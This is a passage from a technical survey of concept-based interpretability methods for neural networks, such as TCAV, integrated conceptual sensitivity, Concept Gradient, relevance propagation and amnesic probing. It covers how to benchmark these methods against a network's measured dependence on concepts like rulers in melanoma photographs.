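Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, combined this method with CAVs. Their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) multiplies the distance from the baseline along the concept direction by the average concept sensitivity on the way:

$$\text{ICS} = v \cdot (a - a') \int_0^1 \nabla h\big(a' + t(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; dt$$

To summarise a class, they average ICS over its images instead of counting signs.

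One of their baselines is $a' = a - \lambda v$, which moves the activation a distance $\lambda$ away from the concept. The line from $a'$ to $a$ then runs along $v$, so ICS is $h(a) - h(a - \lambda v)$, which can be computed without gradients. Pfau and colleagues took the same kind of finite step in Robust CAV, but in the opposite direction.

Their simplest test used noisy images of red or green bars that were either horizontal or vertical. A small network learned to classify the orientation with 100% test accuracy. Changing only a bar's colour changed the network's output by about 0.001 on average, so its dependence on colour was almost zero. Linear classifiers could still detect colour perfectly at all three layers, and colour was significant in the TCAV test at two of them. ICS was near zero for colour and about 0.5 or −0.5 for orientation, depending on whether the bar was horizontal or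 vertical.

Schrouff and colleagues also trained a network to report colour, then calculated a contrast for each concept. The contrast is the concept's score in the network that uses it, minus its highest score for any class in the network that ignores it. An ideal TCAV score is 1 in the first network and 0.5 in the second, so the ideal TCAV contrast is 0.5. For ICS, a higher contrast is better. The table gives medians, with 95% ranges over resampled concept examples.

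| Concept and layer | TCAV contrast (ideal 0.5) | ICS contrast, black-image baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation, layer 1 | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Orientation, layer 2 | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.27 to 0.39) |
| Orientation, layer 3 | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.48) |
| Colour, layer 1 | 0.93 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.47) |
| Colour, layer 2 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.45 (0.38 to 0.50) |
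| Colour, layer 3 | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.64) |

ICS is much more stable than TCAV here. TCAV fails because irrelevant directions often get a score of 0 or 1. But unlike TCAV, ICS both integrates the gradient and keeps magnitudes, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributes. Even without integration, the sensitivities for colour were smaller than those for orientation, so averaging them might have solved much of the problem.

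On more realistic images, the results depended heavily on the baseline. Schrouff and colleagues used photographs of scenes with an unrelated object pasted in, and trained ResNet50 networks to recognise either the object or the scene. The table shows the range of median ICS contrasts over three objects and three scenes. The "uncertain" baseline is a nearby activation at which the network's prediction is as uncertain as possible.

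| Layer of ResNet50 | Step of 100 away from the concept | Black image | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.73 to 0.92 | 0.15 to 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Last convolutional block | 0.48 to 0.75 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Second-to-last block | 0.06 to 0.53 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.00 |

The step of 100 looks best, but Schrouff and colleagues warn that a large enough step makes every direction look relevant and a small one makes none. They left the choice of step size to future work. ICS also wasn't better than TCAV everywhere. At the second-to-last block, the median TCAV contrasts were between 0.37 and 0.70, close to the ideal of 0.5, although their ranges were wide. The ICS contrasts for the three objects at that block were below 0.1 even with the best baseline, and their ranges included zero.

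A baseline that seems neutral may not produce a neutral prediction. The bar-orientation network classified a plain white image as vertical with certainty, and also classified random noise confidently. Moving an activation away from a concept also doesn't necessarily remove the concept from the image. Schrouff and colleagues found images that looked identical to the originals and received the same prediction, but whose activations fell on the opposite side of the concept classifier's boundary.

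ICS also needs an accurate direction, because it projects both the distance and the gradient on $v$. For the last layer of a two-class network with the uncertain baseline, they derive

$$\text{ICS} = \cos^2\theta \,(p - 0.5)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and the weights of the output. A direction with a cosine of 0.1 therefore gets only 1% of the possible score. This explains why irrelevant directions score near zero, but a poor estimate of a relevant direction does too. The square also removes the sign of the cosine, so when $p$ is above 0.5, ICS is positive even for a concept that lowers the probability. An auditor would have to check the sign of $S$ separately.

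The choice between TCAV and ICS could change an audit's conclusion about bias in a network trained on everyday photographs. For the class "basketball", the TCAV scores were 0.85 for perceived gender and 0.91 for perceived race, while the ICS values for both were indistinguishable from those of directions fitted to shuffled labels. Nobody knows how much the network truly depends on either concept, and Schrouff and colleagues note that their result doesn't prove the network is unbiased.

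They also ran a user study, in which 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners guessed whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". Accuracy was 69% without explanations, 65% with concept scores for the class as a whole, and 82% when participants also saw ICS values for each image. The higher accuracy with ICS is weaker evidence than it looks, because ICS depends on the network's output for the image and can reveal the answer. In one example where the network did not predict "zebra", every concept's ICS value was zero.

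### Concepts that are not linear

ICS still represents a concept with one direction for all images. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, replace the linear classifier with any differentiable model $c(a)$ of the concept, such as a copy of the network fine-tuned to predict it. Their score for a single concept is

$$\text{CG} = \frac{\nabla c(a) \cdot \nabla h(a)}{\lVert \nabla c(a) \rVert^2}$$

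We can derive this formula by calculating how the output changes when the concept rises by a small amount $\delta$. The shortest step that raises it by this amount is $\delta\, \nabla c / \lVert \nabla c \rVert^2$. We take the dot product of this step with the gradient of the output and divide by $\delta$. Like TCAV, the formula measures sensitivity, not contribution.

If the concept model is linear, $c(a) = w \cdot a + b$, its gradient is $w$ everywhere. The score becomes $w \cdot \nabla h / \lVert w \rVert^2$, which is the usual concept sensitivity divided by the length of $w$. This division doesn't change the sign, so the TCAV score stays the same.

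This scaling can matter when we compare concepts. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a layer has two units, $a_1$ and $a_2$, the model's output is $10a_1 + a_2$, and the concepts are $c_1 = 100a_1$ and $c_2 = a_2$. The output therefore equals $0.1c_1 + c_2$, so $c_2$ has ten times the effect of $c_1$. With directions of length 1, the sensitivities to $c_1$ and $c_2$ are 10 and 1, which ranks the concepts in the wrong order. Concept Gradient gives the correct values, 0.1 and 1.

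However, Concept Gradient assumes that changing a concept moves the activations by the shortest route, and this assumption can be badly wrong. In the two-unit example from the previous section, $a_1 = c + d$ and the output is $a_2 = d$, where $c$ is the ruler and $d$ is the lighting. The concept model $c = a_1 - a_2$ is exact, with gradient $(1, -1)$. Concept Gradient gives −0.5, although the ruler has no effect on the output, because the shortest way to raise $c$ also lowers $d$. The classifier direction makes the same error, and a more accurate concept model can't fix it.

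Bai and colleagues first tested Concept Gradient on a network with two inputs, where each concept was a sine function of one input. The true effects of the concepts on the output were 0.36 and 0.23. The root-mean-square error was 0.06 for Concept Gradient and between 0.19 and 0.26 for CAVs at three layers. Part of this difference probably comes from the units, because they compared CAV sensitivities per unit of activation with true effects per unit of concept.

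They then used a collection of bird photographs with 112 labelled attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern. For each photograph, they ranked the attributes by importance and measured what share of those labelled as present were in the top 30. The share was 98% for Concept Gradient in all three networks tested, and 73%, 61% and 72% for TCAV. These figures don't match the paper's introduction, which reports a gain of only 6% between the best results of the two methods.

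The test is a poor measure of dependence because it treats an attribute as important whenever it is present. A method would score lower for correctly finding that the network ignores bill shape, while a good attribute detector could score well without using the network's output. Still, the results suggest that the scaling rarely matters in trained networks, because Concept Gradient did about equally well with and without it.

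Estimating the effects of all 112 concepts jointly reduced the share found from 98% to 31%. Bai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an output $x_0 + x_1$ and the overlapping concepts $c_0 = x_0$ and $c_1 = x_0 + 0.1x_1$. The concepts score 1 and about 1.09 when estimated separately, but −9 and 10 when estimated jointly, because $-9c_0 + 10c_1$ is the only combination that equals the output. The joint scores are correct if one concept can change while the other stays fixed, but they don't match what people would call important.

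### Passing relevance back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) calculates contributions by working backwards from the output. The network first processes the image as usual. The output score then becomes the initial relevance, and each unit $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to the units below it in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

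Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times the weight of its connection to unit $j$. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 3 and −1, for a total of 2. It passes on $6 \times 3/2 = 9$ and $6 \times (-1)/2 = -3$, which add up to 6. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the same unit would pass on 180 and −174.

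Several variants reduce this problem. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions, and LRP-z+ excludes negative ones.

In many networks, the basic rule only recombines the activations and the gradient. Suppose every hidden unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the network has no constant terms. If the relevance of each active unit $j$ is its activation times its gradient $g_j$, the rule gives unit $i$ in the layer below a relevance of $R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j$. This is again activation times gradient, so the same holds at every layer. Variants that treat positive and negative contributions differently give other results, but they are also computed from the activations and weights.

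LRP usually produces one heat map of the image, which shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network recognised there. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) produces a separate map for each unit, which in a convolutional network is usually a whole channel. The analyst chooses a unit in a middle layer, runs LRP back to that layer, sets the relevance of all other units there to zero, and continues to the pixels. Since each backward step is linear in the relevance, the maps for all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP map.

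The analyst still has to find out what each channel represents, usually from the images that activate it most. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which the channel is most relevant to an output. This excludes images where the channel is active but the network doesn't use it, and it can give different examples for different classes. One channel that responded to wave-like textures was relevant to birds' feathers, blankets on beds and the water around boats.

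Relevance alone therefore identifies a channel rather than a concept, and linking the two can take a lot of work. With LRP-ε, Dreyer and colleagues needed between 23% and 38% of a layer's channels to cover 80% of the relevance, depending on the network. In a layer of 512 channels, an analyst would have to inspect roughly 120 to 190. An auditor who only cares about rulers may find it easier to label 100 photographs and fit a CAV. Dreyer and colleagues note that their method could also use directions in place of channels, but the analyst would still need to find and name the directions.

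Starting from relevance can reveal concepts nobody thought to test. Dreyer and colleagues found that an object detection network used channels for dog features when it detected frisbees. When they edited the dog out of a photograph, the network missed the frisbee. Setting the dog channels to zero reduced the frisbee score by about 6% when a dog was present, but had no significant effect otherwise. TCAV would have found this only if the analyst had already suspected that dogs mattered and collected pictures of them.

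### Activation, gradient and relevance as importance measures

Dreyer and colleagues also compared the signals directly. They ranked the channels in a layer by each signal, set them to zero one after another from the top, and measured how far the output fell. A better ranking makes the output fall sooner. They repeated this at several layers for 100 predictions in each of four networks: UNet and DeepLabV3+, which assign every pixel to a class, and YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, which draw boxes around objects. GradCAM multiplies each channel's activation by its average gradient.

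| Ranking | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2.83 | 2.10 | 1.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient | 4.45 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.10 |
| GradCAM | 4.41 | 3.79 | 1.81 | 1.11 |
| LRP-z+ | 4.24 | 2.52 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| LRP-γ | 4.51 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 1.34 |
| LRP-ε | 4.54 | 3.25 | 2.43 | 1.42 |

Higher values are better within each column. Ranking by activation gave the worst result in every network, and using the gradient instead improved the result by 21% to 74%. Replacing the gradient with LRP-ε improved the result by about 30% in the two YOLO networks, made almost no difference in UNet, and made it 11% worse in DeepLabV3+. These results are strong evidence that activations alone are a poor guide to importance, but much weaker evidence that relevance is a better guide than the gradient.

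This test also favours relevance by design, because setting a channel to zero removes its contribution, which is what relevance estimates. Zeroing a channel that is inactive in an image changes nothing, even if the output is highly sensitive to that channel. Since the test ranks channels and includes no labelled CAV, it can't show whether a CAV would have done better with the same signals.

A second experiment by Dreyer and colleagues measured how much of each channel's relevance fell on the background instead of the object. They compared this with how much the channel's relevance changed when they altered the background. The correlation was 0.69 for CRP maps, 0.65 for activation maps and 0.25 for GradCAM. Activation maps overestimated the use of the background, with typical errors of 36 to 48 percentage points, compared with 16 to 20 for CRP. However, the check uses relevance, which probably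 gives CRP an advantage.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) makes a similar comparison with directions instead of channels. Fel, Boutin and colleagues found the directions without labels, by approximating each activation as a sum of recurring directions $v_i$, each multiplied by a non-negative amount $u_i$. The derivative of the score with respect to $u_i$ is $\nabla h(a) \cdot v_i$, which is the concept sensitivity if $v_i$ has length 1. Multiplying this derivative by $u_i$ gives the concept's contribution.

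They proved which importance measures are best at the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. There the score is a weighted sum, so, ignoring the approximation error,

$$h(a) = w \cdot a + b = b + \sum_i u_i\,(w \cdot v_i)$$

Removing concept $i$ lowers the score by exactly $u_i (w \cdot v_i)$. Activation times gradient, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and occlusion (setting $u_i$ to zero and measuring the change) all give this value. The paper's appendix has an extra factor of one half for integrated gradients, which appears to be a mistake and doesn't affect the ranking. RISE, which averages the score over many random maskings of the concepts, ranks them in the same order.

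These four methods are therefore optimal in tests that remove or add concepts in order of importance. In a test that removes random groups of concepts, their importance scores correlate perfectly with the change in the output. The plain gradient, $w \cdot v_i$, has no such guarantee. For example, if one concept has a sensitivity of 0.5 and an amount of 3, and another has a sensitivity of 2 and an amount of 0.2, their contributions are 1.5 and 0.4, but the gradient would rank the second concept higher.

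The theorem is less impressive than "optimal" suggests, because at this layer the optimal methods compute exactly what the tests measure. It does not apply to earlier layers, where $h$ is non-linear. When Fel and colleagues ran the tests at four depths of ResNet50, the results were best near the output. The theorem also gives no evidence about whether a direction matches anything a person would call a concept.

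Contributions can still explain individual errors that a class-wide score would hide. Fel and colleagues found that a network relied mainly on peel texture for 90% of the images in the class "lemon". It also misclassified an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof because of its wedge-like shape.

At the penultimate layer, though, sensitivity to a concept is the same for every photograph, so the concept's contribution varies only with the amount $u_i$. To find the photographs in which rulers raised the melanoma score most, an auditor can check once that the sensitivity is positive, then sort the photographs by how strongly the ruler concept is present.

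## How to measure which signal tracks dependence

To compare a TCAV score with a gradient or a relevance score, we need networks for which we already know how much the output depends on a concept. Researchers learn this by changing the concept in the input, training networks on data in which the concept predicts the label more or less strongly, or removing the concept from the activations. These methods can disagree about the same network, so the choice of method can determine which score looks best.

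### Changing the concept in the input

The most direct method is to make two versions of an input that differ only in the concept. If $x$ is a photograph without a ruler and $\tilde{x}$ is the same photograph with one, the effect of the ruler on the network $f$ is $f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) calls this the individual causal concept effect. Its average over many photographs is the dependence $D$ that the auditor wants to measure.

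Making the second version is the hard part. Pasting in a ruler is easy, but it is difficult to make a lesion's border more irregular without changing its size or colour. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) notes that such edits often require a model that already separates the concepts or knows how they cause one another. Any mistake in the edit also introduces a mistake into what is treated as the ground truth. Toker and colleagues make this criticism of CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one concept at a time.

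An alternative is to generate the texts from a known process. A program sets the value of each concept from its causes and some random noise, and a language model turns the values into a text, such as a job application. To make a counterfactual, the program changes one concept and recalculates everything that depends on it, using the same noise. The original and the counterfactual form an exact pair, although both texts are synthetic.

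The recalculation step also shows that "dependence" can mean two things. Suppose clinics use rulers mainly for large lesions, and a network responds only to the ruler. Enlarging a lesion then changes the score only if we also add the ruler that a clinic would have used. The network therefore depends on size if we count effects that come through the ruler, but not if we hold everything else fixed. Anyone building a benchmark has to state which effect it measures. An auditor looking for shortcuts usually wants the effect with everything else held fixed.

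### Training networks with a graded correlation

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) varies how well the concept predicts the label, measured by $\kappa$, the share of examples in which the concept and the label agree. For rulers, $\kappa = 0.9$ would mean that 90% of photographs show either a melanoma with a ruler or a benign lesion without one, and $\kappa = 0.5$ would mean no correlation. One could train a network at each of several values of $\kappa$ and check whether a score rises with $\kappa$.

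However, $\kappa$ describes the training data, and a network may not use every correlation in that data. In one of their tasks, networks had to detect number words in sentences, and sentences with number words were longer. Networks trained in the ordinary way showed no reliance on length, presumably because the number words were easy to detect. A score that rose with $\kappa$ in those networks would be wrong.

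We therefore still have to measure dependence in each trained network. For the number-word task, Kumar and colleagues changed the length of each sentence and recorded how much the predicted probability moved. Where they couldn't edit the concept, they used a *spuriousness score*:

$$\psi = \left| 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the network on the minority group}}{\text{accuracy of a clean network on the minority group}} \right|$$

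The minority group contains the examples that break the correlation, such as benign lesions with rulers. The clean network is trained on data in which the concept never varies. If the audited network gets 60% of the minority group right and the clean one gets 80%, $\psi$ is 0.25. On the number-word data, $\psi$ had a correlation of 0.83 with the effect of editing the input, so it is a reasonable substitute for measuring that effect directly. However, a network can also do badly on the minority group for unrelated reasons.

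### High probe accuracy without use

Networks trained with a concept held constant, like the clean network in the lens experiment, help detect false alarms. Belinkov's review describes an experiment with such networks from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020). The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For the tense experiment, they trained some networks on only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, and others on equally many ordinary pairs. They then fitted probes for tense to both sets of networks. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

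Each cell of the table gives probe accuracy after ordinary training, then after training with the property held constant. Guessing gives 50%.

| Network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4% / 82.2% | 76.6% / 75.7% | 75.5% / 74.4% |
| Recurrent network, averaged states | 82.9% / 82.8% | 79.5% / 78.8% | 76.1% / 75.5% |
| Recurrent network, last state | 80.4% / 78.4% | 81.5% / 78.9% | 72.7% / 72.8% |

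Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors and the full training set, accuracy for tense in the averaged recurrent network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random vectors, holding tense constant made almost no difference. Ravichander and colleagues also tested strings of letters, inserting "c" at random into half of them, and the networks still encoded its presence well above chance.

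These results show that a probe can be 80% accurate for a property that the task never required. We can't conclude that probes fail to separate networks that use a property from networks that don't, because nobody measured whether the ordinary networks used tense. If they didn't, we should expect similar accuracies. Testing whether probes can separate the two kinds of network requires measuring use and probe accuracy in the same network.

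### Removing the concept from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for BERT by removing a property from its activations and recording whether it still predicted the right word. They fitted a linear classifier for the property and, for a classifier direction $v$ of length 1, replaced each activation vector $a$ with

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v$$

This sets the projection on $v$ to zero. They then fitted a new classifier to what remained and repeated the process until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

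In the main experiment, the input contained the word BERT had to predict, so BERT started with 94% accuracy. The table gives the results for removal at the last layer.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
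| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

In the clearest case, probes detected phrase boundaries far better than guessing, but BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose slightly when Elazar and colleagues removed this information. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers.

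They also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance. From the table, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word accuracy is about −0.09. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the drop partly reflects how many directions they removed. BERT's activation vectors have only 768 entries, so removing 738 directions of any kind greatly reduces accuracy. If we subtract the effect of removing random directions from each drop, the rank correlation becomes 0.58. With only six properties, neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

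They tested whether they had removed only the intended property by giving the true labels back to the model and training a new output layer. For coarse part of speech, word accuracy recovered from 62% to 97%. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 74%, so removal had probably destroyed other information too. When they hid the word from BERT, removing grammatical relations reduced accuracy from 57% to 4.7%, but so did removing random directions, so the drop is not evidence that BERT depends on grammatical relations.

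#### Damage to other information

Kumar and colleagues argue that removing a concept can harm a network that never used it. They prove that a wide-margin classifier may use task features to predict a concept even when the concept's own features separate the examples perfectly.

For example, let a layer have a ruler unit $r$ and a melanoma unit $m$, and let the network's score be $m$, so it ignores rulers. Four kinds of photograph are equally common:

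| Photograph | $r$ | $m$ | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, ruler | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Benign, ruler | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign, no ruler | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Melanoma, no ruler | −3 | 1 | 2 |

The sign of $r$ alone identifies the rulers, but the direction with the widest margin is $(1, 1)$ because it moves the two closest cases further from the boundary. Removing this direction changes the score from $m$ to $(m - r)/2$. The network can now only guess for half the photographs, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that it had relied on rulers. The altered network does depend on rulers, because its score now includes $r$. A second round of removal would leave nothing. The mean-difference direction in this example is $(1, 0)$, and removing it would correctly leave the score unchanged.

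Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that could not have learned to use the concept. One judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Repeated removal reduced this classifier to guessing at every level of correlation except $\kappa = 0.5$. In the number-word task with $\kappa = 0.8$, stopping as soon as accuracy fell didn't help. At that point, editing the concept changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before removal.

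A drop in accuracy is therefore poor evidence of dependence, but the absence of a drop is more informative. If the output is no worse after the procedure removes the concept, and possibly other things too, the remaining layers probably didn't need the concept. However, the removal is only linear. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still recover it with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal.

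#### Checking the intervention

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) propose testing an intervention before trusting it. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They changed BERT's representation of whether the subject is singular or plural, then used separately trained probes to check that this representation had changed and that the one for the other noun had not.

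They compare the probes' probabilities using *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

$$d(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

*Completeness* is 1 minus the distance between the probe's output and the intended result. If the goal is a plural subject and the probe assigns 90% to plural, completeness is 0.9. *Selectivity* is 1 minus the fraction of its maximum possible change that the other property moved. If the probability that the other noun is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.5, selectivity is $1 - 0.3/0.8 = 0.625$. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.74.

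Canby and colleagues found no method that was reliable at every layer. Replacing a property with its opposite value was far more reliable than removing it, which suggests that criticism of removal shouldn't be applied to all interventions on activations. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a newer replacement method with perfect completeness on Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M, though a simpler method was more selective on one set of agreement sentences. These checks still use probes to judge results, so they share some weaknesses with the methods they evaluate.

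A benchmark for CAVs also unfairly favors scores that use a direction $v$ if its ground truth comes from moving the activations along that same $v$. ICS with a baseline of $a - \lambda v$ would agree with such a test perfectly, because the two are the same calculation. Input edits avoid this circularity, so they should be the main source of ground truth wherever we can make them.

### What each score estimates

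A score can also look bad because the benchmark measures a different kind of dependence than the score does. If a network predicts melanoma whenever it detects a ruler or a skin marker, a ruler is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. Adding a ruler to a plain photograph raises the network's melanoma score, but removing the ruler from a photograph that also contains a skin marker changes nothing.

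Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, claim that TCAV measures necessity. They define it as the average amount of the concept in the inputs that the network assigns to the class:

$$\text{necessity} = \mathbb{E}[c(x) \mid h(x) = 1]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the network's yes-or-no prediction, and $c(x) = a \cdot v$ is the projection of the activation onto the CAV. Conversely, they define sufficiency as the average prediction among inputs with the concept.

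The theorem covers the last layer and the average sensitivity, not the usual fraction of sensitivities that are positive. It assumes that the activation $a$, the output weights $w$ and the CAV $v$ all have length 1, and that the network assigns an input to the class when $w \cdot a$ exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is close to 1, every activation in the class points in nearly the same direction as $w$. Then $a \cdot v$ is close to $w \cdot v$, which is the concept sensitivity, so necessity and average sensitivity nearly agree.

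The theorem guarantees an error below 0.1 only if the threshold is at least 0.99875, which puts every activation in the class within 3 degrees of $w$. With a lower threshold, necessity and sensitivity can differ substantially. For example, let $w = (1, 0)$, $v = (0, 1)$ and the threshold be 0.5, and let every input in the class have the activation $(0.71, 0.71)$. The necessity is 0.71, but the sensitivity is 0 because the score uses only the first unit.

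The definition of necessity is also observational. If every photograph that a network classifies as melanoma contains a ruler, rulers count as necessary even if the network ignores them. Feng and colleagues point out that their measures need only concept labels and predictions, with no CAV or gradient, which makes them useful baselines. But they measure how the concept and the prediction occur together, and the theorem doesn't establish that TCAV measures the effect of removing the concept.

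The table matches each score with the measurement that gives it a fair test.

| Score | What it estimates | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Whether the layer encodes the concept | New labelled inputs; no test of dependence |
| Average concept sensitivity | The effect of slightly more of the concept | A small edit to the input |
| TCAV score | How often that effect is positive | The share of inputs whose score rises after a small edit |
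| Contribution, or ICS | How much the concept adds compared with a baseline | Removing the concept from inputs that have it |
| Observational necessity | How common the concept is in the predicted class | Counting labels; no test of dependence |

The match is only approximate, because each concept score also assumes that its direction represents how the concept really changes the activations.

### Comparing a score with the truth

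Once $D$ is known for each audit, *rank correlation* measures how well a score ranks the audits by $D$. It works for scores on arbitrary scales, including TCAV scores and LRP relevances. Toker and colleagues use a similar measure, *order-faithfulness*, which is the share of pairs of concept changes whose effects the explanation ranks correctly, so guessing gives about 0.5.

A good ranking can still produce many false alarms. An auditor deciding whether to investigate a network needs a threshold, which we can set using audits of networks known to ignore the concept. If we allow 5% of these audits to exceed the threshold, we then measure the share of real dependencies that also exceed it. This takes many audits, because with only 20 networks that ignore the concept, 5% is one network, and the threshold depends almost entirely on one or two unusual cases. TCAV can also make a 5% rate impossible.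 If 30% of the irrelevant concepts score exactly 0 or 1, any threshold that flags those extreme scores has a false-alarm rate of at least 30%.

When the truth consists of shares that add up to 1, total variation distance shows how much importance a score puts in the wrong place. Suppose a network's true dependence on rulers, skin markers and band-aids is $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$, and a method estimates $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$. The distance is

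$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.6 - 0.4| + |0.4 - 0.3| + |0 - 0.3|\big) = 0.3$$

The method assigned 30% of the importance to band-aids, which the network does not use. Rank correlation can miss this kind of error completely. An estimate of $(0.4, 0.31, 0.29)$ has the right order, but its distance from the truth is still 0.29. But turning scores into shares discards their signs and overall size, so a network that barely responds to any of the three concepts looks the same as one that responds strongly.

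### A fair comparison

The following protocol combines the controls in these studies, none of which ran the whole procedure. The researcher first trains many networks at different values of $\kappa$, with several random starting weights at each value. Including different architectures and tasks would make the results more general. The researcher then measures $D$ for every network by editing inputs that were not used to train the network or fit the directions.

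Every signal that needs labels then gets the same labelled examples, and all signals use the same layer and the same method of summarising many inputs, unlike in the earlier comparison of TCAV with ICS. Researchers who want to choose the best layer for each signal should do so on separate networks.

The baselines should include the length of the mean difference, which uses no gradient and measures how strongly the concept shifts the layer, and the gradient times the mean difference. The second is already a CAV score, so a gain over it shows what a fitted classifier or a more complicated calculation adds. Measuring what concept labels add also requires baselines without labels, such as the length of the gradient.

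Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels show how high a score can be by chance. Untrained networks show how much of the score comes from the architecture and the images. However, adding a ruler to an image may still change an untrained network's output a little, so the right comparison is with the network's measured $D$, not an assumed value of zero.

The final step is to measure the evidential value of the CAV score $T$ beyond the baseline scores $Z$. The researcher fits the regressions with and without $T$ on one group of networks, then uses both to predict $D$ for networks that neither has seen. The gain is the reduction in mean squared error (MSE) as a share of the variance in $D$:

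$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{MSE}(Z) - \text{MSE}(Z, T)}{\text{Var}(D)}$$

If the variance of $D$ is 0.04 and the errors are 0.016 and 0.014, the baselines explain 60% of the variance and adding the CAV score raises this to 65%. The gain can be negative if $T$ mostly adds noise.

The held-out data should be whole networks rather than photographs, because each network provides only one value of $D$ for a concept. Holding out concepts is a harder test and closer to a real audit, where nobody has measured $D$ for the concept. Some networks should also have the same $\kappa$ but different dependence. Otherwise, a score could do well just by tracking how strongly the concept and the label were correlated in training.

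### Faithfulness without a known answer

For most networks in use, nobody has planted a concept or measured its effect, so several researchers have proposed metrics that don't require either. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) compare explanations with human annotations. They study post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which project a network's activations on a set of CAVs and train a new classifier on the projections. One metric compares each concept's weights across bird species with annotators' descriptions of those species. Another measures how many of the most important concepts are present in the photograph, and a third checks whether the concept's heat map is in the right place.

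In many cases, the concepts the models ranked as most important weren't in the photograph. When they were, the heat map often covered the whole bird or the wrong part. This is good evidence that the directions represent something other than the concepts they are named after. But a good result would not show that the explanation correctly describes how the network works. If a network recognises ducks by the water around them, an explanation that names the bill and highlights it would still do well on all three metrics. The weights also belong to the new classifier, which may use different concepts from the original network.

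Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, instead ask whether an explanation can reproduce the network's outputs. Their method, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), applies to the last layer and to concepts that an algorithm found without labels. It multiplies the amount of each concept in the activation by the concept's importance for a class, adds the products to predict the class score, and measures the total variation distance between the predicted and actual class probabilities.

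One test checked SURF and two earlier metrics against explanations of known quality. The perfect explanation used the network's own output weights. Of the worse ones, the first randomised only the importances, and the second randomised the directions as well. The first three columns of results show how often the reconstructed output had the same top class as the network's output.

| Explanation | ICE metric | ConceptSHAP metric | SURF | SURF distance |
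|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

The ICE metric doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect that they are random. The ConceptSHAP metric trains a small network to reconstruct the output, and this network reconstructed it best from random concepts, much as a flexible probe can fit meaningless labels. SURF ranks the three explanations correctly, but its distances for the two random ones are nearly equal.

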